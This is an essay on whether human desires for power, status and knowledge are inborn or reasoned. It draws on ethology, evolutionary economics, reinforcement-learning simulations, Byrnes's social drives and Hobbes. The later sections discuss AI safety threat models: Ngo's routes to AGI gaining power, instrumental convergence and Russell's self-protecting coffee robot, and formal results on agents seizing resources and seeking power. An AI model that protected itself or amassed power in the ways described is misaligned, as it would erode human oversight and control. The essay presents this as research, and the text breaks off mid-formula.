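# Whether human drives for power, influence and knowledge are innate or arise from instrumental reasoning

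## The question and its possible answers

Power, influence and knowledge help with almost anything else a person might want, so it is hard to tell why people seek them. Natural selection may have built these desires into the human brain. People may instead work out that power, influence and knowledge serve their other aims, or they may seek them at first because they are useful and learn through experience to want them for their own sake. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about inborn motives since Darwin. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have joined them more recently, because they often reason from human ambition to what an AI system might do.

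An accountant might want to become head of her department for different reasons. She may like rank without having learned to, as people like sugar. She may have reasoned that the head earns more and is harder to dismiss, which matters because she has a mortgage. Or she may have received praise and better treatment after every step up, at school and in earlier jobs, until she came to want the next step without thinking about what it would bring. All three would look the same to a colleague, because in each case she stays late, volunteers for visible projects and takes care around the director.

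### Two questions in one

Asking whether a drive is innate or instrumental combines two questions. Suppose an accountant wants a particular post. The first question is whether she now wants it for its own sake, which makes it a final goal, or because it helps her get something else, which makes it an instrumental goal. The second is whether her genome specified the desire or she acquired it during her life. Answering one question does not settle the other, so there are four possible combinations.

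| | The genome specified the wanting | She acquired the wanting |
|---|---|---|
| **Final goal** | Rank feels good to her, and would have done without any history of reward | Rank brought rewards so often that she now wants it for itself |
| **Instrumental goal** | She wants safety, and has an inborn expectation that high rank brings it | She wants money and security, and has worked out that promotion brings them |

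The simple opposition leaves out the top right-hand cell, which holds desires that are both final and learned. A learned drive is a motive that a person acquires because its object was repeatedly followed by reward. The person then pursues that object without calculation. An innate drive, in the cell to its left, depends on a primary reward, a reward signal that inborn circuitry triggers without any earlier association. The calculating accountant uses instrumental reasoning, which means she chooses an action because she represents it as a means to a further goal. For that she needs a world model, a learned representation of how things are and what would follow from her actions.

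The bottom left-hand cell is the strangest, since it combines a means with an inborn belief about what that means will achieve, but it is not absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that children have innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents, numbers and space. Rank is not one of their four domains, but the claim that people have an inborn expectation about what rank brings would be of the same type.

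Suppose the firm offers the accountant the salary and the job security without the post. If she accepts happily, she wanted the post as a means. If she still wants it, some part of the desire is final. Her response wouldn't show whether she was born with that part or picked it up, because she would refuse the offer whether the liking was inborn or thoroughly learned. Observing adults can therefore at best separate final desires from instrumental ones (the rows of the table), while separating innate desires from learned ones (the columns) takes evidence about development, heredity or other species.

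Real motives can also fit more than one cell. A person can want a post for the money and also enjoy the rank. William James argued in *Principles of Psychology* (1890) that most instincts exist to start habits and then fade away. If he was right, a child's first attempts to get her way could come from an inborn impulse, while the same behavior in adulthood could come entirely from habit.

### Evolutionary reasons and individual motives

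The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished two ways of explaining behaviour, and *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, a paper on exercise, applies his distinction to people. Proximate causes are the biological or psychological mechanisms that control behaviour here and now. Ultimate causes are the reasons natural selection favoured the behaviour. If high-ranking ancestors left more surviving children, that is part of the ultimate explanation of the accountant's ambition. But her own motive need not involve children, since she may want to run the department without wanting any.

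The fact that power was useful to our ancestors does not show that people want it because it is useful. A person could simply like power and never have considered what it is for. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggests how humans might have come to value useful strategies for their own sake. Their ancestors spent a long period learning from reinforcement before any of them could plan towards distant outcomes. A creature that cannot work out that a strategy is useful will follow it more reliably if it values the strategy in itself, and its descendants may keep that value after they have learned to plan. This order of events is plausible, but the account does not establish which strategies humans came to value in this way, or whether power was among them.

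The same distinction applies to learning. *Behavior analysis and behavioral neuroscience* follows behaviour analysts, who study how consequences shape behaviour, in dividing ultimate causes into natural selection and conditioning during a lifetime. On this scheme, the accountant's years of praise explain why she has the desire, much as her ancestors' surviving children do, but neither is what she desires. So someone who calls power "useful" could mean that it helped her ancestors reproduce, that it was useful to her in the past, or that it serves the plan she is now following, and only the last makes it an instrumental goal.

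Another mistake is to treat a present benefit as an evolved function. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* reserves "function" for the effect that selection favoured and treats other benefits as possibly incidental. Power, for example, can greatly benefit someone in a modern firm whether or not selection ever favoured a desire for it.

Some biologists think Mayr's scheme is too simple because what organisms do also changes the environment that later selects among them. Kevin Laland and colleagues have therefore argued that the distinction is no longer useful. But *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, which examines that dispute in research on human cooperation, finds that both sides still think the two kinds of explanation are worth keeping separate.

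### What "innate" can and cannot mean

Researchers have struggled to apply the word "innate" consistently to behaviour. By the early 1920s, psychologists' lists of human instincts ranged from two entries to 110, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), tried to make the word more precise by tying it to an experiment. If a songbird raised without hearing its own species sing still produced the typical song the following spring, they counted the song as innate.

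In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning, pointing out that a deprivation experiment shows only that the thing withheld was unnecessary. An isolated animal still has an environment, and some behaviour that appears in every member of a species, isolated or not, depends on feedback from that environment as it develops. One of his examples was pecking in chicks, which Lorenz took to be inborn but the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced to movements that the embryo makes inside the egg. Lehrman complained that researchers who call a behaviour "innate" stop before investigating how it develops. Kuo had made a similar charge in the 1920s, when he mocked instinct theory as "finished psychology".

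Tinbergen largely conceded, and by 1963 he was calling "innate" a "heuristically harmful" term. Lorenz kept a revised version of the concept. He now said that no trait is innate in itself, but that an animal's fit to its surroundings reflects information, and one can ask where that information came from. For example, people grow calluses where their skin rubs. Ostriches hatch with calluses already in the right places, so the information about where their skin will rub must have come from their ancestors, through natural selection.

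Lehrman accepted that selection shapes behaviour. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that it favours genomes that guide development towards useful characteristics in a normal environment, but added that the path from the fertilised egg to the adult is "devious". A drive for rank could therefore be an evolved adaptation and still need playmates, rivals or particular treatment by adults to develop.

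The word "innate" misleads because it has several meanings. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted six, including present at birth, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions and rejected all but eight. A writer may prove that a trait is innate in one sense and then assume that it is innate in another. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* describes a common inference of this kind, from "this is an adaptation" to "this is innate" to "this does not depend on learning", as highly unreliable.

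Ordinary judgement is little help in deciding whether these drives are innate. In questionnaire studies about birdsong, people readily called a trait innate if it was typical of the species, even when the description suggested that the environment could alter it. Scientists answered much as lay people did, though the sample of scientists was small. By that standard, a widespread desire for status would count as innate without any study of children. A different bias may affect judgements about knowledge. *People's Intuitions About Innateness* (Berent, Platt and Sandoboe, 2019) reports, from eight experiments, that the more strongly people associated a trait with thinking, the less innate they judged it to be. The traits were items of knowledge, such as the belief that objects hold together, so the finding may not extend to the desire for knowledge. Still, it is a reason to distrust any intuition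 that ambition must be innate while curiosity is learned.

"Innate" also cannot mean that a gene contains the desire. Genes specify the order of amino acids in proteins, and their other effects follow indirectly from that. It also makes no sense to ask what share of one woman's ambition came from her genes, just as it makes no sense to ask how many centimetres of her height did. Geneticists can instead estimate how much of the variation between people, in a given population and range of environments, is due to genetic differences. If everyone wanted status equally, there would be no variation to explain, and this method could not show where the desire came from.

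The claim that a drive is innate is still defensible in a narrower sense, which is that the genome specifies the drive's reward signal. Given a normal upbringing, the brain reliably develops circuitry that responds to a certain kind of event as rewarding, even if that event has never predicted another reward. The drive may still need time and experience to be expressed. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain what the event is and how the circuitry detects it.

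### Power, influence, status and curiosity

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through control over other people. Influence is the ability to change what others do or believe, whether by force, office, persuasion or reputation. Status is the standing that others grant a person, shown through their attention and deference. Rank may rest on dominance, gained through fear or force, or on prestige, which others freely grant for skill or merit. Power, influence and status often go together, but a technician who controls a company's passwords has a good deal of power and perhaps no status. A retired champion keeps her status long after losing influence over the sport.

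Curiosity is wanting information for its own sake. An accountant who studies the new tax rules only to impress the director wants knowledge but is not curious in this sense. As the LessWrong post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* points out, an agent could also learn without curiosity, by investigating only when it expected the answer to be worth the effort.

There are reasons to expect the drives for status, power and knowledge to have different origins. Status depends on how other people behave towards you, and even a small child can see some of that behaviour, such as who gets looked at and who gives way. Power in the broad sense does not look the same from case to case, since it may consist of a signature on a budget or a majority of votes, so it is less obvious what inborn circuitry could respond to. Curiosity does not require other people, and one person's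 discovery does not reduce anyone else's knowledge, whereas one person's rise in rank pushes somebody else down.

One evolutionary account does separate them. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* proposes fifteen kinds of end-state that would have benefited an ancestor, each with its own "mental engine" to drive behaviour towards it. These include recognition of status by another person and investment in knowledge, such as where the fruit trees are blossoming or predators lie in wait. The list is based on what would have been useful, so it suggests hypotheses about motives but does not by itself show that any of them is inborn.

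In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap warned that sorting behaviour by what it achieves is a convenience, like arranging documents in a filing system, and that psychologists go wrong when they take the categories for natural kinds. His warning applies to any list of human drives. "The drive for power" may be one of these convenient categories. An accountant's wish to give orders, her dislike of taking them and her pleasure in being consulted could have three separate causes, even though they all lead her towards the same position.

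### Ngo's statement of the problem

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, took up the human case while asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might come to hold power over people. He distinguished three routes:

1. The AI pursues power as a means to its other goals.
2. The AI pursues power for its own sake.
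3. The AI gains power without aiming at it, for instance because people hand it over.

Ngo calls an AI "influence-seeking" if it pursues power either as a means or as an end, so his term covers both rows of the table above.

Most of the debate has concerned power as a means. It draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Ngo notes that this seems intuitive because everybody has experience of it. People earn and save money, and can imagine being much better at it if they were cleverer. But he writes that evolution has ingrained in humans many useful short-term drives, "in particular the drive towards power itself", so it is difficult to determine from this experience how far people seek influence because they have reasoned that it will serve larger goals.

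History does not settle the question either. Ngo observes that humanity could conquer the world without anyone planning over centuries, because many individuals each extended their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further. This is a good argument against inferring a grand strategy from the result, but it doesn't explain why individuals took those small steps. Someone may improve a spear because the problem interests him, because others will admire it, or because he is thinking ahead to next week's hunt.

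Ngo's passage also assumes that evolution ingrained a drive towards power. Others dispute this, and he offers no separate evidence for it. The difficulty he raises does not depend on this assumption, because a learned drive would obscure the role of reasoning just as much.

He distinguishes an AI system's design objective from its own goals, a distinction that resembles Mayr's for organisms. The design objective is what a designer or selection process has shaped the system to do well at, and the system's own goals may be different. Insects maintain complex societies without understanding them. Similarly, a program could become rich on the stock market without understanding how its wealth affects society, which would be an example of the third route.

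Even a drive that evolution installed can change its object. Some people now hope to affect the world centuries after their deaths, although evolution never selected significantly for caring about events so remote. Ngo argues that people frame their goals in whatever concepts they have, so their goals broaden as their concepts do. He expects something similar of trained systems. An AI that has always received reward for accumulating resources might adopt the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible", which would be a learned final goal.

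Whether the human precedent carries over to AI depends partly on whether one compares training to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. In the evolution analogy, training corresponds to natural selection and the trained system to the evolved organism. In the lifetime-learning analogy, training corresponds to a person's learning between birth and adulthood.

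## The view that evolution built the drives in

If evolution built the drive in, the accountant's liking for rank needs no more explanation from her own life than a liking for sugar. The British psychologist William McDougall took this kind of view in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), where he listed self-assertion among the human instincts. By instincts he meant inherited dispositions to notice certain kinds of things, feel a particular emotion about them and act accordingly. He thought self-assertion needed an audience and brought elation. Friedrich Nietzsche had gone further in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), where he wrote that living things seek above all to discharge their strength, and that self-preservation is only a frequent result. This reverses the idea that creatures want power because it helps them survive. The American psychologist David McClelland, who measured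 a "need for power" from the stories people made up about pictures, only partly shared the view that the drive is innate. He came to think that people acquire the need through experience, on top of an inborn satisfaction in having an impact.

A list of instincts does not explain why animals have many separate drives. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, so it could have produced animals that want nothing but descendants and seek food, allies and rank only because they see that these help.

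### Why selection would reward a means

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want things other than descendants. They show that a creature with a perfect understanding of causes and probabilities would do strictly better if it wanted only descendants. But no creature is born with that understanding, and a lifetime is too short to acquire it. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. The birth also comes months later, so an animal that learned only from births would have very few chances to learn before it died.

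Evolution can adjust what an animal likes much more easily than it can give the animal knowledge. Some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection will favour the degree of liking that leads to the most healthy offspring, even if carrots help through a complicated process involving vitamin A. Building an understanding of that process into the brain would take far more trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a couple of dozen pages can describe basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands. A taste for rank could likewise spread without anyone inheriting knowledge of what rank is good for.

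In their model, an animal makes one decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as a chance to eat. It succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It doesn't know p or q, so it estimates them from noisy signals, using a single rule that it must apply to every kind of signal. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and accepting is worth y in itself. The animal accepts whenever y + δ is greater than zero, where δ is its estimate of p − q, whereas the best policy is to accept whenever p is greater than q. If its estimates were flawless, y should be zero, but when they are not, selection will almost always favour some other value, which means that the animal wants the act for its own sake.

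An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to social life. Suppose an ape can spend the afternoon either grooming a powerful companion or feeding. Its actual chance of success is 62% if it grooms and 60% if it feeds, but it can't foresee that the companion would take its side in a fight next month. It therefore estimates the chances at 57% and 60%, so δ is −0.03 and it feeds. If grooming also carries a reward of 0.05, it grooms instead. If a leopard is nearby and the ape puts grooming at only 45%, it leaves despite the reward, which is too small to outweigh the danger.

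This also suggests why selection would install a reward rather than a fixed response. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture slides, notes that nature and individuals may each have information the other lacks. A reward lets both kinds of information affect the decision. The ape inherits a general bias towards keeping allies, and its decision can also take into account the leopard it sees.

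### Which benefits need their own reward

According to Samuelson and Swinkels, the reward for an action should reflect only the part of its evolutionary value that the animal does not already grasp, so the theory does not imply that selection rewards everything useful. If an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it, courtship needs no reward of its own. Even when the animal does not grasp an action's full value, a reward matters only if the animal is close to indifferent about taking the action, because only then can a small added reward change what it does.

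The case for an inborn drive is much weaker for kinds of power whose benefits are easy to foresee. A man who can take the first cut of the meat because nobody dares to stop him can see what his position brings him. If he likes meat, there is little selection pressure for him to enjoy the position itself. The benefits of being well thought of are slower and more scattered, such as help that someone may offer next year or a quarrel that never starts. The value of information is even harder to foresee, because people often have to learn something before they can tell what it is good for. The theory therefore gives the most support to an inborn curiosity, a good deal to an inborn wish for other people's good opinion, and the least to an inborn wish for command.

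What selection builds in also depends on which facts stay the same over generations. In one of the economists' examples, the best way to hunt changes quickly and the hunter can observe the change, while the danger of famine persists through many years of plenty. Selection should therefore give the hunter's own judgement more weight in hunting than in eating. The economists argue that this produces temptation, and that a steak on the table is harder to refuse than one that must still be hunted because leaving a steak within reach uneaten feels worse. They do not discuss rank, but if being an outcast was always dangerous and the ways of winning respect kept changing, then by the same reasoning selection would favour an inborn reward for respect and leave the methods to learning.

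### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested the general idea by simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguished the fitness function from the reward function, which researchers usually treat as one. The fitness function scores an agent's whole life, as reproduction does for an animal, while the reward function is what the agent learns from during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness when agents learn from it across a range of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

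Their simulated world was a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners changed only from one life to the next. At each step the agent could move, eat or drink. Eating satisfied its hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness and was useful only because a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of one in ten at each step.

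The agent learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. Singh and colleagues then tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They measured how much fitness agents accumulated over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function had these values:

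| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function got more reward when it was not thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. Fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value gave any advantage. With some other reward functions, the agents spent far more of their time not thirsty but ate less, because relief from thirst was so rewarding that it interfered with eating.

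In this world, water is valuable only for what it makes possible, as power is supposed to be for people. Agents born wanting it did better than agents that had to discover its use. The experiment also shows how an inherited drive and learning can complement each other. The reward reflected a fact that was true in every world, that thirst prevents eating, and each agent learned during its life where the water was. Similarly, a person could inherit a desire for status and learn whose opinion matters in her firm.

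The comparison is limited because the experimenters gave every agent a signal indicating whether it was thirsty, so the search only had to attach a value to that signal. A brain has no ready-made signal for power, and the experiment does not show how a genome could attach reward to something so abstract. A second limit is that the experimenters tried every candidate reward function in turn, which evolution cannot do. Later work partly addresses this second limit. Barto (2010) started from random reward functions, improved them step by step according to their effect on fitness, and reached high-performing ones in the same hunger-and-thirst world. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards evolved through simulated births and deaths. Too much food stopped this evolution, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

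Those results suggest that selection could hardly have produced a drive for rank unless rank made a real difference to how many children people had. Zeng, in *Dominance in humans*, reviews evidence that dominance affects reproductive fitness independently of prestige, and argues that people have a specialised psychology for it. Cheng (2010) proposed that each route to rank has its own inborn motive, "hubristic" pride for dominance and "authentic" pride for prestige. Such findings fit the view that evolution built the drives in, but rank would be linked to number of children even if people sought it entirely by calculation, and adults may have learned to feel either kind of pride.

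### Limited planners and better ones

Unlike Q-learning agents, people plan, and a creature that can see several steps ahead might not need a reward for each step. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) examined this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using agents that looked a fixed number of steps ahead.

Their simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designers cared only about the number of worms eaten. Some birds received a reward only for eating, while others also received one for actions they had not recently taken in the same place. The researchers tuned the balance between the two rewards separately for each planning depth from zero to nine.

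A bird that looked no steps ahead acted at random, so no reward could help it. A bird that looked eight or more steps ahead could always plan a path to the worm, so the extra reward added nothing. At depths in between, the extra reward helped a great deal, because it led a bird too far away to foresee the worm to explore systematically and come within range. In some cases, a bird with the extra reward did as well as a bird that lacked it but could plan two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that for agents without any such limits, an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal never brings an advantage.

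But a planner also needs a good picture of the world. In another of their experiments, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see the worm until it reached it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random (0.006). With the added reward, it ate 0.0745. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153 without the added reward. So a creature that reasons a long way ahead but has a poor picture of the world, much as a human child does, can still benefit from inborn curiosity.

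These experiments are most relevant to the drive for knowledge, since a reward for doing something one has not done recently is a simple form of curiosity. They support an inborn drive for power only by analogy, because the bird was alone in its world and had nobody to command or impress.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies which rewards are inborn in the human brain, makes a similar argument about people in *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, an online exchange. A perfect planner who needed allies for a raid would try to fit in only when that helped. A human who relied on planning would often fail to think of it, or not bother. Someone who wants to fit in for its own sake will sometimes do so for no benefit, but will more often have allies when he needs them. As evidence, Byrnes cites people who cannot feel pain, who are often careless about injuring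 themselves even when they know it will harm them later. Knowing the consequences is therefore a poor substitute for a reward or penalty felt now.

Natural selection is therefore less likely to give a better planner an innate taste for approval, and Byrnes does not expect the argument to apply to artificial general intelligence. Humans could still have kept such a taste from ancestors who acquired it before they could plan, because everyone starts life as a poor planner.

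### Byrnes's list of social drives

Byrnes denies that people have an inborn drive to lead. In *Social status part 2/2* he begins with two people who must choose between pizza and sushi. Whoever leads gets the food she prefers, and since this holds for any preference, everybody has some reason to want to lead, even without a special drive. He compares this with how people avoid danger. They stay away from cliff edges partly from inborn fear and partly because they understand what a fall would do. They don't play with loaded guns because they understand the danger, while only inborn fear stops them from playing with large spiders they know to be harmless.

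He does think that inborn social drives contribute to ambition. One makes it rewarding to feel liked or admired, and another makes it rewarding to feel feared. People with either drive tend to end up in positions where they can lead. He also counts curiosity as inborn. In his account, the desire for knowledge has its own drive, the desire for status comes from a drive for something close to it, and the desire for power in general has no drive of its own but comes from instrumental reasoning and the social drives together.

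By 2025 Byrnes had folded the first of these social drives into a broader one, which he calls "Approval Reward" in *Social drives 2*. It makes it pleasant when other people, especially friends and idols, feel good about you or what you are doing, and unpleasant when they feel bad. It leads people to seek admiration and credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they look up to. When you bring a friend good news, Byrnes thinks her pleasure is enough to make you enjoy it, and any gain in prestige is a by-product. On a theory centred on prestige, you enjoy it because she will think more highly of you afterwards. He admits that the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

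Byrnes traces Approval Reward to a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He takes the drive to feel feared to have a separate circuit, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* only sketches, so his account of dominance is much less developed than his account of prestige. Approval Reward may also explain less than he claims. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that it can't be what first led people to punish those who break norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that the habit would start from ordinary anger at people who get in one's way, and that approval would take over once everyone had learned to read the sign. The reply is reasonable, but it means that punishing norm-breakers, one of the main ways people influence each other, does not come from Approval Reward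 alone.

### Byrnes's argument of May 2025

Byrnes had inferred that the desire for admiration is inborn because it appears early and reliably, varies in strength from person to person, and persists even where admiration brings no other benefit. In May 2025 he added an argument based on how brains learn. He argued that if a person wants to do something, either the action has regularly come within a second or so before primary reward, and still does, or the person consciously has a further goal in mind, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. Since people who enjoy admiration are usually not thinking about its long-term benefits, he concluded that admiration must itself bring primary reward.

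The argument depends on learned values lasting only while rewards continue. In the kind of learning that Byrnes has in mind, the brain compares what it expected with what it got and corrects the expectation. Once rewards stop following an action, each repetition removes part of the action's learned value. If each repetition removed 10% of the remaining value, only about 12% would be left after twenty. A taste for praise that came purely from past treats should therefore fade in an adult who often gets praise but nothing else with it. If it does not fade, something must still be reinforcing it.

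But learned values can support each other over gaps much longer than a second. Singh and colleagues explain that a learning system comes to treat whatever predicts primary reward as rewarding in itself, and can then learn to value whatever predicts that. Praise might lead to an invitation, the invitation to a dinner and the dinner to food. If the chain ends in primary reward often enough, praise can stay attractive even when no primary reward immediately follows it and nobody is thinking about dinner. Byrnes allows for such chains in *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for* but says they work less well than a direct reward. That is a claim about strength and speed, whereas his argument holds only if the chains fail. Habits are another difficulty for his argument. A driver checks her mirror without thinking of collisions, and no primary reward follows the glance.

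Even if he is right that some primary reward follows admiration, the reward may not be for the admiration itself. An admiring person tends to smile and speak warmly, and is unlikely to attack. If people are born liking smiles and feeling relief when a threat passes, admiration would bring primary reward every time without any inborn drive to be admired. His argument is good evidence that the pleasure of status doesn't come entirely from calculation. It is weaker evidence that the genome specifies a reward for status in particular, and it gives little support to an inborn desire for power, which people often pursue as a means to something else.

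### What the view predicts

If a drive appears before a child could have learned or worked out what its object is good for, that is evidence that the drive is inborn. Late appearance doesn't rule this out, because inborn drives can mature late, as sexual desire does. If young children already cared about being admired, that would count heavily against reasoning as the source. It would count somewhat less against learning, because a child depends on other people's goodwill from birth and could learn its value early.

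The drive should also persist when it brings no benefit. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes writes that when someone important to him compliments one of his posts, he feels an urge to reread it, which he regards as a waste of time. He thinks he is faintly imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it. He also expects people to feel at least a slight reluctance to do what a friend would disapprove of, even when they are sure the friend will never know. Such a desire would be evidence of an inborn drive only if it lasted without any reward for longer than a learned desire would.

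Finally, there should be circuitry dedicated to the drive, and it should be more or less active in some people without any difference in their intelligence. Byrnes thinks this happens in one form of sociopathy, in which the body's arousal is low and other people's approval has little effect. He cites the psychologist Martha Stout, who says the best clue that somebody is a sociopath is an appeal for pity. Most people dislike being pitied because it is the opposite of being admired, but someone who wants other people's goodwill only for what he can get from it would not mind. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for it is a clinician's impressions. The circuit itself is still hypothetical. For hunger, researchers have identified one group of neurons that is active in a hungry animal and a neighbouring group that is active in a full one. Byrnes expects two similar groups to mark other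 people as friends or enemies, and so to govern whose approval feels good, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them yet.

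## The view that people reason their way to power and knowledge

There may be no brain circuit for ambition, which would explain why nobody has found one. People have ordinary desires, such as for food, safety and company, and they can often see that power would help satisfy them. If that is the whole explanation, an accountant who wants to run her department wants it as a means to something else, just as she wants an umbrella to stay dry.

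### Hobbes on power after power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651). In a passage from chapter 10, reprinted in the course text *Hobbes on Power*, he defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". In chapter 11 he rejects the idea that happiness is the rest of a satisfied mind, because people have desires for as long as they live and want to be sure of satisfying tomorrow's as well as today's. He concludes that everyone has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He adds that greed is not always the cause, since a man who would be content with moderate power still needs more to be sure of keeping what he has.

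Kings are in the same position and try to secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done that, Hobbes writes, they develop a new desire, which may be for fame, for ease and pleasure, or for being admired for some skill. So even on his account, some people go on to seek admiration after they no longer feel the need for security.

In chapter 13, Hobbes explains why security is hard to get without a government. He argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Someone who plants a field and builds a house can therefore expect others to take them, and the safest course is to overpower possible attackers first. Hobbes concedes that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, and conquer more than their safety requires. He thinks this gives everyone else a further reason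 to seek power, because people who would happily live within modest bounds could not hold out for long by defence alone. If he is right, a few people who love conquest can make a whole population compete for power, so the competition is poor evidence that most of them enjoy it.

Hobbes treats honour largely as a sign of power. People obey, flatter and give way to those they think can help or hurt them, so a reputation for power is useful. Yet he lists glory as a cause of fighting separate from gain and safety, and says that men fight for it over trifles such as a word or a smile. Even this could be partly instrumental, because a man who avenges an insult also warns onlookers. Fame after death is harder to explain this way, since the dead can't use their reputations. Hobbes answers that fame may benefit their descendants, which makes it a means, but also that people enjoy imagining it while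 they are alive, which makes the thought of praise pleasant in itself.

Hobbes, the best-known defender of the instrumental account of power, explained curiosity differently, taking at least some of the desire for knowledge to be a passion. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Leviathan Quotes*, he calls the desire to know why and how "a lust of the mind", found only in humans, and says that the delight it brings exceeds any brief bodily pleasure.

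### Rank without a taste for rank

Economists have asked whether people would compete for status even if they did not care about it. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1991), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, begin with Adam Smith's remark that people want riches for the good opinion that comes with them. They argue that this good opinion is useful because markets do not allocate everything. People cannot simply buy a respectful audience, the best seat at a dinner table or an attractive husband or wife. They define status as the ranking that determines who gets such things.

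Their simplest model concerns marriage and works as follows:

1. Every father starts with the same wealth, and divides it between his own consumption and a bequest to his son.
2. Women differ in some quality that all men value and that nobody can buy or store.
3. Couples share what they consume, so a woman with several proposals accepts the richest man. The richest son marries the woman with the most of this quality, the next richest marries the woman with the next most, and so on.
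4. A father cares about his son's welfare, so he has a reason to care how his bequest compares with those of other fathers.

Since the fathers start out equal, any of them could copy any other, so in equilibrium they must all be equally well off. The father whose son will marry the woman with the least of the quality saves what he would have saved if marriage did not depend on wealth. The others save more, until the extra sacrifice cancels out the gain from a better match.

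An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each father has 100 units of wealth, weights both generations equally and gets logarithmic utility from consumption, and the women's quality runs from 0 to 1. A father whose son marries a woman of quality 0 saves 50 units, compared with about 81 for quality 0.5 and about 90 for quality 1. The fathers who save more are no better off than the one who saves 50, and sons from equal families end up with unequal wealth. These fathers care only about consumption and about whom their sons marry, though an observer might conclude that they crave rank.

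Cole and colleagues left a taste for status out of their model because it would not explain why societies differ. People have an extra reason to save in a society where status comes from wealth, but not in one where it comes from ancestry. The strength of the desire for wealth should therefore depend on what wealth can get people in their society.

The model shows that people can compete for rank without a taste for it, but real people might still have an inborn one, especially if rank brought better marriages over many generations. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about foreseeable benefits counts against this, since a father needs little foresight to see that wealth will help his son marry.

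### Instrumental convergence

Hobbes's argument assumes little about what people want, since power is likely to help them satisfy future desires, whatever those turn out to be. The instrumental convergence thesis applies a similar idea to intelligent agents in general. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that some means would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (quoted in Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). The means usually proposed include survival, resources, information, better thinking and keeping one's options open.

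The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the idea with a robot that has to fetch coffee, an example that he and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued about in 2019. The robot has no built-in desire to survive, but it can't fetch the coffee if somebody destroys it first, so it has a reason to protect itself. If its only goal is to fetch this one cup, that reason disappears once the coffee arrives. A robot with a built-in desire to survive would go on protecting itself after that.

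A similar argument applies to resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe of separate regions, one of which the agent does not care about. Taking resources from that region may still yield at least as much as it uses up, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. The agent then loses nothing by taking the resources, and gains if it can use them elsewhere. It will trade with others only as long as trade brings in more than force would. The agent behaves much like Hobbes's invader, except that it takes no pleasure in conquest.

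The best-known mathematical result comes from Alex Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains it in a simplified form. An agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest possible total. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

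POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

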